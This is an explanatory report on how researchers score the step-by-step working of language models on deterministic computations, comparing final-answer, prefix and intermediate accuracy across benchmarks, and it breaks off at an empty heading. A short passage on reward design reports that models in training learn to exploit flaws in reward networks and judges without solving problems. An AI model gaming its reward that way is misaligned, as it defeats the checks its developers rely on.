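# Process accuracy and intermediate accuracy: scoring the steps of a multi-step computation by a language model

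## Scoring a computation step by step

Process accuracy is the general name for scores that grade the working a language model writes out on the way to an answer. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received. When a calculation has many steps, the model can give only the answer, or it can write the intermediate results first. For many calculations, an ordinary computer program can work out the correct intermediate results, so a researcher can mark the model's working against them line by line. Researchers can combine these marks into one score in several ways. Different methods can rank the same pieces of working in different orders, and researchers disagree about which score to report.

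Scoring the steps of a computation can help diagnose why a model failed. A wrong final answer on a long but simple task doesn't reveal whether the model didn't know what to do or knew but slipped while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that critics have mistaken such slips for an inability to reason, because on the puzzles in question the models follow the correct plan for many steps before they go wrong. Checking the steps also matters in practice. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, point to software agents that carry out an explicit plan through a chain of tools, where one skipped or mistaken step can silently corrupt the result.

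### States, steps and traces

The state of a computation is everything it must carry from one step to the next. For someone adding up a restaurant bill, the state is the running total. The state is also a running total in the main task used by Sinha and colleagues. The model has a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it receives one or more of those words and must look up their values and add them to the total.

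In other tasks, the state includes more than the latest number. Panda and colleagues give their models written procedures in which each new value combines two earlier ones, which can lie up to seven steps back. Executing such a procedure correctly requires keeping track of as many as eight values, because a later line may use any of them. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the state of a Python program as the current values of its variables plus the program's position in its control flow.

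The state need not contain numbers. In *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) use tag systems, a very simple model of computation in which the state is a row of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first symbol, appends the string the rules prescribe for it to the end of the row, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. For example, if the row is B A E E C, the rule for B is "append D", and the system deletes two symbols at a time, the next state is E E C D.

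A step is one application of a rule that turns the current state into the next. If s₀ is the starting state and fᵢ is the rule for step i, then

sᵢ = fᵢ(sᵢ₋₁).

A trace is the sequence of intermediate states or steps that a model writes before or with its answer. The gold trace is the sequence of correct states, and the executor is the program that computes it.

Each step can be scored this way because the tasks are deterministic. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, explain the term using the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A deterministic machine has "a single uniquely defined next step" at every point, so the starting state and the rules determine every later state. There is therefore only one correct version of each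 line of the working, and a scorer can check it without judging whether it is reasonable.

In Lima and colleagues' set-up, one Turing machine inverts a row of eight binary symbols and halts after nine steps. The language model receives the rule table and the "work tape", carries out one step, and writes the new tape between a pair of markers. The work tape is a string that records the written symbols, the machine's position and its internal mode, and "state" here means this whole string. (For a Turing machine, computer scientists use "state" more narrowly, to mean only the internal mode.) A Python program carries out the same step, and the researchers compare the results. They also ask the model to explain the seven small operations that make up each step, because such explanations tend to improve accuracy, but they score only the tape.

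Other researchers obtain their gold traces in much the same way. Panda and colleagues use an executor that parses each procedure, runs it line by line and returns every intermediate value, including the infinities and undefined results from division by zero. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator that produces the question, answer and gold states together.

Essays and most mathematical proofs do not have this property, because a writer can often choose among several good next moves. Solving an equation is a borderline case because one can expand brackets first or collect terms first. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses a canonical order of steps for each problem, so there is a single sequence to compare against.

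Even with a gold trace, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. Lima and colleagues look for the expected tape. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* uses SymPy, a computer-algebra library, to check the model's expression against the correct one. Panda and colleagues accept a step if its value is within 0.1 percent of the correct one, which is sensible when some inputs have three decimal places. These choices determine whether a difference in notation or rounding counts as a computation error, so two papers that use the same formula can report different scores for that reason alone.

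### The scratchpad

The practice of having a language model write out its intermediate states goes back to *Show Your Work*, by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021). Models of that time could write short programs but could seldom predict their output, and they struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of an algorithm in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and then the answer, 86. For Python programs, the model wrote each executed line together with the values of the local variables. The researchers scored the output and the trace separately. On human-written programs, their best model got the output right for 46.0 percent of the test examples and the whole trace right for 41.9 percent, so a few correct outputs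 followed a faulty trace.

Later work treated predicting the trace as a goal in itself, not just a way to reach an answer. *CWM* (2025) presents a model trained on records of running Python code, and more than 96 percent of the program states it predicted matched the real ones exactly. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) also lets the user steer the prediction with debugger commands, such as setting a breakpoint. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, the scratchpad keeps earlier results available for reuse but does not constrain or validate the move from one state to the next. The steps therefore have to be checked by something outside the scratchpad.

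### A running example

The example computation starts from 5 and applies six operations in order: add 3, multiply by 2, subtract 4, add 7, multiply by 2, subtract 10. The state is a single number. The table shows the gold trace beside three traces that a model might write.

| Step | Operation | Gold trace | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | × 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
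| 3 | − 4 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | + 7 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | × 2 | 38 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| 6 | − 10 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 27 |

Trace A contains one error, at step 3, where it gives 16 − 4 = 13. Every later operation is correct for its input (13 + 7 = 20, 2 × 20 = 40, 40 − 10 = 30), but the error makes each later value wrong, including the final answer.

Trace B contains the same mistake and then another. After 13 the next state should be 20, but the trace has 19, which happens to be the gold state. The second mistake cancels the first and the last two operations are correct, so the trace ends on 28.

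Trace C is flawless until the last subtraction, where 38 − 10 comes out as 27.

Only B has the right answer, although it contains more arithmetic mistakes than A or C. As Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out at the start of their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a correct answer does not imply that the trace before it is correct. C has a wrong answer, but its only faulty line is the last.

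The example has only six sums so that readers can check them by eye. A strong current model could easily compute them. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, could execute more than 2,100 steps of their running-sum task in a single turn. The same mistakes can occur in a trace of two thousand lines, where the choice of score matters more because nobody will check every line by eye.

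### The same names for different formulas

Lee and Hockenmaier call the field's terminology "highly unstandardized", and "step accuracy" is a good example. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires reading their definitions first.

Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of samples in which the model correctly updates one state to the next, even if the earlier state was wrong. Wu and colleagues define step accuracy at step i as the share of problems in which the state at step i equals the gold state. In step 4 of Trace A, the model moves from 13 to 20. This step is correct under Sinha and colleagues' definition because 13 + 7 is 20, but wrong under Wu and colleagues' definition because the gold state is 19. Once a long trace has gone wrong, the same text can score close to 100 percent under the first definition and close to zero under the second.

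*AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses "step accuracy" in a third sense. A language model acts as a judge and labels the steps another system took, and step accuracy is the share of its labels that match the reference labels. It therefore measures how well the judge labels steps, not how well the other system carried them out.

One quantity can also have several names. Sinha and colleagues use "task accuracy" for whether a run has been free of error from the start, as does *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), a study of models that simulate simple state machines. A newcomer would probably take "task accuracy" to mean that the final answer is right. Wu and colleagues call the share of processes completed without error the "pass rate". Nye and colleagues use "trace exact match", which for a program also requires the right sequence of executed lines. *CWM* calls the share of states that match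 the gold trace "observation exact match".

Panda and colleagues define the "correct prefix" as the fraction of steps before the first incorrect one, where a step is correct if it follows from the model's own earlier values. Apart from the tolerance for rounding, this method finds the first error in the same place as a comparison with the gold trace, because the model's own values match the gold values until that error. The two methods differ only on later steps, which the prefix excludes.

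"Process accuracy" has no fixed meaning either. In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use it for their own formula, which measures the share of gold conclusions that a model derives but gives full marks to any fully correct chain that reaches the right answer. A score whose name suggests that it covers the whole working may also leave out the states. The "derivation accuracy" in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* covers the final answer and the operations applied, but the paper evaluates the states that the model writes down separately, under two further definitions of correctness.

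From here on, process accuracy means any score of a trace against the gold trace. Where a paper uses the name for its own formula, this report also gives the formula. Intermediate accuracy always means the share of intermediate states that match the gold states, including matches that come after an error. This report uses "step accuracy" without a qualifier only when it is a paper's own term.

### Four positions

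The disagreement about scoring is over what a marker should do after an error. In the fourth line of Trace B, for example, the model has 13 and should add 7, but it writes 19.

Final-answer accuracy scores only the answer. The marker sees that the 28 at the bottom is correct and never reads the 19 on the fourth line. Prefix accuracy stops at the first error, so marking ends at 13, one line before the 19, which again has no effect on the score. Lima and colleagues build this rule into the experiment and halt the run as soon as the model produces an invalid step.

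The two remaining methods both score the line, but with opposite results. The 19 is right under intermediate accuracy, which counts every state that matches the gold state, because 19 is the gold state at step 4. It is wrong under local step accuracy, which scores each step from the model's own previous state, because 13 + 7 is 20.

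## The case for scoring only the final answer

Final-answer accuracy needs one comparison per problem. If a model attempts N problems, yₙ is the correct answer to problem n and ŷₙ is the answer the model gives, then

final-answer accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷₙ = yₙ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. The working does not appear in the formula. Trace B scores 1, and Traces A and C score 0.

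Scoring only the final answer saves work mainly because the scorer doesn't have to find the model's intermediate states in its prose. Computing the gold trace adds little work, since the program that produces the correct answer passes through the correct states anyway. Finding the model's states is harder because models format their work differently. One numbers its lines, another writes a table, and a third restates the instructions under step headings without computing anything. A scorer who reads only the answer has to find one value per problem instead of one per line. If a parser misreads one value in a hundred, and the misreadings are independent, it reads a single answer correctly 99 percent of the time but an entire 95-line trace correctly only 38 percent of the time.

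Answer scoring also accepts any valid method. In the running example, a model may combine − 4 and + 7 into + 3 and go straight from 16 to 19. Its trace (8, 16, 19, 38, 28) has five states instead of six and contains no mistake. The step checker that Panda and colleagues use would record a skipped step after 16 and end the correct prefix there. That is fair in their experiment because their prompt forbids skipping, but someone who only wants the answer has no reason to object to the skipped step.

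Some models show few or no steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest answer accuracy of the 15 models that Panda and colleagues tested, at 60 percent, yet it wrote down intermediate values in only 15.5 percent of its outputs, and a step score can't assess the rest. Other times the steps are omitted deliberately. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a training prompt that tells the model to return the answer without any reasoning. Only an answer score can compare a model that shows no steps with one that writes them all out.

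### The argument from repeated tests

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the best reply to the worry that a model may reach the right answer by wrong steps. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, they took 26 algorithms from a standard textbook, including ones for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths, and wrote each one as plain-English instructions. They ran three OpenAI models on ten random inputs per algorithm, and GPT-4 gave the right answer in all 260 cases.

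Zheng and colleagues decided against checking every step of these runs. A checker would have had to carry out each step itself and compare the results, and handwritten search patterns could not reliably extract the values from free prose. Human annotators would have had to read 260 outputs of up to 100 lines each, and would still have made mistakes. The researchers also argue that checking the steps was unnecessary. Because each state depends on the one before, a more complex algorithm makes the result harder to guess without doing the computation, so a model is less likely to pass every test for the wrong reason.

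Suppose a faulty run still ends on the right answer with probability g. A model whose runs are all faulty then passes all k independent tests with probability gᵏ. If g = 0.3, it passes one test 30 percent of the time, three tests 2.7 percent of the time, and ten tests about six times in a million.

This calculation rules out a model that always goes wrong, but one that makes occasional mistakes is harder to rule out. If a model goes wrong on one problem in ten, again with g = 0.3, it answers each problem correctly with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 and passes all ten tests 48 percent of the time. About 28 percent of those perfect scores would include at least one faulty run. Over 260 tests, however, the same model would have roughly a one in 150 million chance of a perfect score, so GPT-4's result is much stronger evidence than ten out of ten on a single algorithm.

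Zheng and colleagues checked the intermediate states for five algorithms whose states were easy to extract. GPT-4 got every state right in every run, which is consistent with the argument. There were a few exceptions among the weaker models. For instance, GPT-3.5-Turbo got one of ten answers right on breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network, but produced no fully correct trace. On a different benchmark, ProcBench, Fujisawa and colleagues also found that final-answer accuracy rose and fell with the share of fully correct traces.

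In the same check, scoring the answer also revealed errors that scoring the states missed. For the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which looks for a short string inside a longer one, the researchers scored a table that the algorithm builds before the search begins. GPT-3.5-Turbo got the whole table right in 80 percent of runs but the answer right in only 30 percent. A step score covers only the states that someone chose to extract, so it can miss errors elsewhere in the computation that make the answer wrong.

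### Where the argument fails

The formula gᵏ holds only if a faulty run's chance of passing each test is independent of the other tests. But a shortcut that works on one input will often work on all of them. In the binary search task, the model should find a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but the prompt lists each number with its position, as in "A[8] = 18". A model asked for the position of 18 can copy the 8 without halving the range at all. The same shortcut would work on every test of this kind, so adding more tests would not expose it.

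Sorting has the same weakness. Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all turn a given list into the same sorted list, so a tester can't tell from the answer which of them the model carried out, if any. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs a sorted list, but someone testing whether the model follows a prescribed procedure learns rather little from the answer.

Zheng and colleagues have some indirect evidence against shortcuts. When they replaced their English instructions with Python code for the same algorithm, GPT-4's average fell from 100 to 65.4 percent. On the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, it fell from 100 percent to zero. If the model had used a shortcut that bypassed the instructions, their wording should not have mattered so much. But binary search, where a shortcut is easiest to imagine, stayed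 at 100 percent under both prompts, so there is no such evidence for that algorithm.

The argument also weakens when g is large. In one task, the model has to decide whether a row of brackets is balanced, so random guessing is right half the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 66 percent. If faulty runs are also right half the time, a model could reach that score by executing 32 percent of the cases correctly. In another task, the model gives the length of the longest subsequence that two short strings share. There are so few possible answers that random guessing scores 44 percent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 38 percent.

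A model can get the right answer by luck more often than a range of 23 possible answers suggests. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studies word problems whose arithmetic wraps around at 23, as a clock's does at 12. A blind guess should be right about 4 percent of the time, but a program that always answers zero scores about 15 percent, because one zero in a chain of multiplications makes the whole product zero. A zero also erases any earlier mistake in the product, so a faulty run can still end in the right answer. On the hardest of these problems, 31.6 percent of one model's right answers came with an invalid trace.

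### What counts as a correct answer

To apply the formula, the scorer must choose which part of the output is the answer. Zheng and colleagues take the value in the last line. Panda and colleagues ask the model to put its answer between two tags, and they score the first tagged answer. They also compute a more generous score that accepts the output if any tagged answer is right. The two scores differ by only 0.03 percentage points on average, though the gap is larger for a few smaller models. The generous rule is still risky because it gives a model that lists several candidates several chances to be right.

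Many scorers try several rules in turn to find the final answer. The program in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks for an answer after a row of hash signs, then inside a box, then after the words "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number. The last rule almost always finds a number, but it may not be the answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes another problem with a widely available scoring script. The script assumes that a full stop is a decimal point, so it would misread the German 1.234, which normally means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four.

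These details can change a ranking. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and compared pattern-matching scores with the verdicts of a language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5 percent of the time. On more than 60 percent of open mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B gave its answer in a format that pattern matching could not read. Pattern matching understated its accuracy on those problems by 30 points and moved it down 13 places. A compromise is to have a language model find the answer and a program compare it with the correct one. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), such extractors agreed with human checks in 95 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the task.

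*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts outputs with no readable answer as wrong, along with crashes and timeouts. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from the calculation. Its stated reason is that they reflect genuine faults of the model, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. That seems to be a reason to count them as wrong, since a model that repeats one character forever has not solved the problem. The exclusion has little effect on that study's results, because only 1.3 percent of a checked sample was unreadable.

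Leaving out missing answers could raise scores a great deal on long computations. Panda and colleagues report that missing answers make up 28.8 percent of wrong answers on 5-step procedures and 43.1 percent on 95-step ones. At the second rate, a model with 20 right answers out of 100 would have about 34 missing ones, and excluding them would raise its score from 20 to about 30 percent.

Rounding is the least visible choice. Panda and colleagues round the model's answer and the correct one to three decimal places before comparing them. Some of their division problems have answers as small as 10⁻⁴⁴, which round to zero, so the scorer accepts any number that also rounds to zero. Some of their multiplication problems have answers near 10¹⁹⁰, where rounding to three decimals has no effect and the model must match every digit that the executor stores. A tolerance relative to the size of the answer,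 like the one they use for steps, would treat the two cases alike.

### Rewarding the answer in training

Developers also use the final-answer score to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, gives the rule as "check the destination, skip the path".

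The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The accuracy score depends on whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. The format score depends on whether the model puts its reasoning between the designated tags. Neither score depends on what the reasoning contains. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

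For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If Traces A, B and C formed a group of three, all in the right format, B would get +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each. Training would make all of B more likely, including its two arithmetic mistakes, and would make C's five correct lines less likely, along with its incorrect one.

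DeepSeek had several reasons to score only the final answer despite this bluntness. A second neural network usually scores the reasoning steps, and DeepSeek found that during long training a model learns to exploit its flaws instead of solving the problem. Retraining the network to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's abandoned attempts, adds that the developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also suspected that holding a model to human patterns of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones.

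Most of these reasons are much weaker when a gold trace exists. In a running sum, the steps are well defined, and a program can check each one as reliably as it checks the total. The suspicion about human patterns still applies, because a gold trace also prescribes one route to the answer.

Training recipes published in 2026 still follow this approach where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes simple rules and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify, and uses a language model with a marking guide for the rest. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) uses exact match to give a right-or-wrong reward on problems with a single correct answer. It uses a judge model only where no such check exists, because models learn to exploit judges. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that recent studies of this kind of training reward the final answer almost exclusively.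 Companies that keep their recipes private may do otherwise.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

These arguments all concern right answers, and an answer score is much less informative about a failed run. Zheng and colleagues also tested four algorithms that need heavy decimal arithmetic, and all three models scored zero. The researchers had to read the outputs to discover that GPT-4 had followed the instructions step by step but miscalculated, sometimes guessing a decimal number and continuing as if it were right. GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored zero on several network algorithms, partly because the computation exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. The scores don't distinguish these two failures, although better arithmetic would help with the first and a higher text limit with the second.

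Traces A and C pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The model made its mistake halfway through A and only at the last subtraction in C, yet both traces score 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards based on the answer do not show which step caused the failure. The wrong answer does not show this either. A reader who sees only the 30 at the end of A might guess, correctly, that the model made a mistake at step 3, but a model that made no mistake until the last line and then subtracted 8 instead of 10 from 38 would also have written 30.

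## The case for counting correct steps up to the first error

Counting the correct steps before the first mistake shows where a computation failed, which a wrong answer alone does not. Trace A first fails at step 3 and Trace C at step 6.

The count stops at the first error because each step takes the previous state as its input. A model that writes 13 instead of 12 at step 3 is working on a different problem from then on. If a later state matches the gold trace anyway, as in Trace B, a second mistake has cancelled the first, and the match hardly deserves credit. If the later steps are correct for the wrong input, as in Trace A, they show that the model can add 7 to 13, which is not a step in the original problem.

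*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a run of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which the later steps are worthless. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With seven disks, this takes at least 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It then output about 40 more moves and a statement that the puzzle was solved. Some of those 40 moves may look like moves in the correct solution, but they refer to an arrangement of disks that doesn't exist.

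Stopping at the first error also makes comparisons between models fairer. Until then, every model works from the same inputs. Afterwards, one model may have an easy number to multiply and another a hard one, so their later steps no longer test the same thing. The "progress" score that Lima and colleagues use for Turing machines follows the same principle. Researchers have also tried rewarding models in training for the correct steps before the first error.

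### Four scores for one trace

Fujisawa and colleagues turned this idea into formulas for ProcBench. Let t₁, …, t_N be the states of the gold trace and p₁, …, p_M the states that the model writes. The starting state doesn't count because the question supplies it. M can differ from N, since a model may stop early or write too many lines. The four scores are

prefix match length: PML = the largest k for which pᵢ = tᵢ at every step i from 1 to k (0 if the first state is wrong);

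prefix accuracy: PA = PML / max(N, M);

sequential match: SM = 1 if PA = 1, and 0 otherwise;

final match: FM = 1 if p_M = t_N, and 0 otherwise.

Sequential match is the same as full-trace match, and averaging final match over many problems gives final-answer accuracy. The table shows the results of the formulas for the three example traces and for two more that differ from the gold trace only in length.

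| Trace | States written | PML | PA | SM | FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 16, 13, 20, 40, 30 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8, 16, 13, 19, 38, 28 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8, 16, 12, 19, 38, 27 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops early | 8, 16 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs on | 8, 16, 12, 19, 38, 28, 28, 28 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the denominator is the longer of the two lengths. If the scorer divided by the number of lines the model wrote, a model could write 8 and 16, stop, and score 100 percent. If the scorer always divided by six, the two surplus lines in the last row would not lower the score.

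With this denominator, the number of lines after an error can affect the score, even though their content doesn't. If Trace A continued for six more lines, its score would fall from 2/6 to 2/12, although the model made its mistake in the same place.

### What ProcBench found

ProcBench has 23 types of task. The instructions for each one spell out the whole procedure, so the model needs almost no outside knowledge and doesn't have to search for a method. In one task, the model deletes letters from a string one at a time and writes down the string after each deletion. For example, it starts with "hchouumkd", deletes c, u, h, k, d, o, h and m in that order, and ends with "u". In other tasks, it rotates part of a string, counts letters word by word, or sorts a string by swapping characters. Each task has ten problems at every length from 2 to 25 steps, which makes 240 per task and 5,520 in total.

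Fujisawa and colleagues tested seven models available in 2024. The models answered in free text, so GPT-4o converted every answer into JSON, a structured data format. A program then compared the result with the gold trace, counting two states as a match only if they were identical. The scores therefore also reflect any mistakes GPT-4o made in the conversion.

| Model | Prefix accuracy | Full-trace match | Prefix accuracy of the failed traces |
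|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.698 | 0.496 | 0.40 |
| o1-mini | 0.641 | 0.432 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.443 | 0.278 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.378 | 0.230 | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 0.362 | 0.229 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.230 | 0.093 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.110 | 0.13 |

The last column is calculated from the other two as (PA − SM) / (1 − SM). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got the full trace right on about half of the problems. Full-trace match scores all failed traces as zero, but o1-preview's were correct for the first 40 percent of the trace on average, compared with about 15 percent for GPT-4o-mini's.

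The two scores can also rank models differently. On the shortest problems, with two to six steps, GPT-4o got further than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average (prefix accuracy of 0.631 against 0.589), but Claude finished more of the procedures (full-match rate of 0.455 against 0.396). Which model follows instructions better depends on whether a partly completed procedure is useful to the user.

Every model did worse on longer problems. On problems with 17 to 25 steps, o1-preview matched the full trace only a third of the time, though its prefix accuracy was still 0.599. The share of its traces that failed at the first step hardly changed with length. This suggests long problems are harder mainly because they have more steps where the model can fail, not because it goes wrong from the start.

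The average prefix length rose with the length of the problem and then levelled off. Fujisawa and colleagues interpret this plateau as a sign that models can reliably complete only a limited number of steps. That may be true, but the plateau is weak evidence for it, because a model with the same small chance of error at every step would also produce one.

A stronger objection to prefix scores is that final match, as mentioned earlier, rose and fell with the stricter scores. Scoring only the final answers would therefore have been enough to show how performance declines with length. The likely reason is that most of the states in ProcBench are strings or lists, and a wrong string rarely turns back into the right one. In the deletion task, for example, no later step restores a letter that the model dropped by mistake. Errors disappear more easily in the multiplication problems of Puduppully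 and colleagues, because of the zeros. Even in ProcBench, however, the final answers don't show how many steps each failed run completed correctly before its first error.

The best newer models score close to the maximum on ProcBench. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists scores of 96.6 for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 95.0 for GPT-5.2, 92.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even the small Seed2.0 Mini scored 80.1. The results table has one figure per model and doesn't label which of the benchmark's four scores it is, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement is large whichever score it is, since o1-preview had 69.8 for prefix accuracy and 49.6 for full matches on the same scale.

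The ranking among the newer models is less certain. All six figures for other companies' models are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if 40 problems were each marked right or wrong, but ByteDance Seed's figures for its own models are not. The company may have tested the two groups on different numbers of problems, so a gap of one or two points between the two groups means little.

### Longer traces from computer programs

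Problems with 25 steps no longer separate the best models, but a program with loops can produce a trace of almost any length. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) generated random Python functions and asked 20 models to trace each function's execution line by line. The functions use only addition, subtraction, equality tests, simple list operations, conditions and loops, so no single line should be difficult. For each executed line, the model writes the line number and the new value of any variable that changed. The prompt includes four worked traces of the same function with other inputs.

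The benchmark, L0-Bench, has four groups of 500 problems, with traces averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. Sun and colleagues report the share of traces that are entirely correct and the average number of steps before the first error. They don't score anything after that error. An additional reason to stop there is that, in a program, a wrong value can send the model into the wrong branch of a conditional or out of a loop too soon. The model's trace and the gold trace may then follow different lines of the program, which would make comparing them position by position meaningless.

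The gold traces average 125.8 steps across all four groups. OpenAI's o1 averaged 122.2 steps before its first error, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning averaged 118.6. But Claude completed 95.1 percent of the traces without error, compared with 92.0 percent for o1.

The reversal occurs because Claude failed less often than o1, but much further from the end. o1 lost 3.6 steps per problem on average and 8 percent of its traces failed, an average of about 45 steps lost per failure. Claude lost 7.2 steps per problem and 4.9 percent of its traces failed, which comes to about 147 steps per failure. Claude is the better choice here for a user who needs a complete trace. Someone who can detect the first error and redo the rest by other means would have less to redo with o1.

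Among weak models, the number of correct steps before the first error is more informative than full-trace match, because these models complete so few traces. Llama 3.1 8B completed 6.5 percent of the traces and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 completed 3.8 percent, but Llama averaged 33.2 correct steps and the Qwen model 8.7. The step count alone does not explain this difference. Sun and colleagues note that the Qwen model often failed to finish its preliminary reasoning within the output limit, so many of its failures did not come from executing a line wrongly.

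### The first wrong move

The best-known use of this kind of measure is in a dispute about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival's agent. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. To find where the solutions failed, the researchers ran each list of moves through a simulator and recorded the first move that broke the rules.

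Unlike prefix accuracy, this measure doesn't need a gold trace. Any legal move counts as correct, even a pointless one. A model could slide the smallest disk back and forth between two pegs for hundreds of moves without an error. The position of the first wrong move therefore measures how long a model keeps to the rules, and it can overstate the model's progress towards the solution.

The models failed surprisingly early. A puzzle with eight disks takes at least 255 moves, but the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. With ten disks, which take at least 1,023 moves, it came around move 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong around the fourth move of a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare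 on the web. Writing the solution algorithm into the prompt hardly helped in the two puzzles where the researchers tried it.

They also found that models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, which they take as a sign that the models don't apply one consistent method. A few contrasting runs are not enough to support that inference, because the position of the first error varies widely by chance. A model with a constant 1 percent risk of error per move would fail before move 50 in about 39 percent of runs and get past move 100 in about 37 percent, regardless of the number of disks.

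### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had produced much of the collapse. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The clearest mistake was in the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. A model scored zero on these cases even if it correctly answered that the puzzle was unsolvable.

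Another objection was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks. Some models also stopped before the limit and wrote that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, although the test had too few trials for firm statistics.

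When revising their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Their main finding still holds without these puzzles. Most models already failed on Hanoi before nine disks, well within the limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. Lawsen attributes this to models stopping on their own because they wrongly estimate how much they can write.

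The first wrong move helps show why a model failed. A list that breaks off early contains no illegal move, so an output limit can't explain an illegal move at position 40 of 255. Abbreviation might explain some of these cases, because if a model skips some moves and then resumes, the next move it writes will often be illegal in the simulator's position. But neither abbreviation nor an impossible puzzle plausibly explains a failure at the fourth of 11 moves.

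Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in how models choose words caused the failures. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2 percent of those puzzles. Random word choice is therefore not the main cause, though a model that always picks the most likely token can still make an occasional mistake, and a single mistake makes the list wrong.

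Lawsen's successful programs are consistent with the failed lists of moves because the two tasks test different abilities. Writing a short recursive program shows that a model knows the algorithm. Listing 255 moves tests whether it can keep track of the disks while carrying the algorithm out, and a score that stops at the first error measures only this second ability. A low score is fair evidence against using the model to execute algorithms, but much weaker evidence that it can't reason.

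### Where the score misleads

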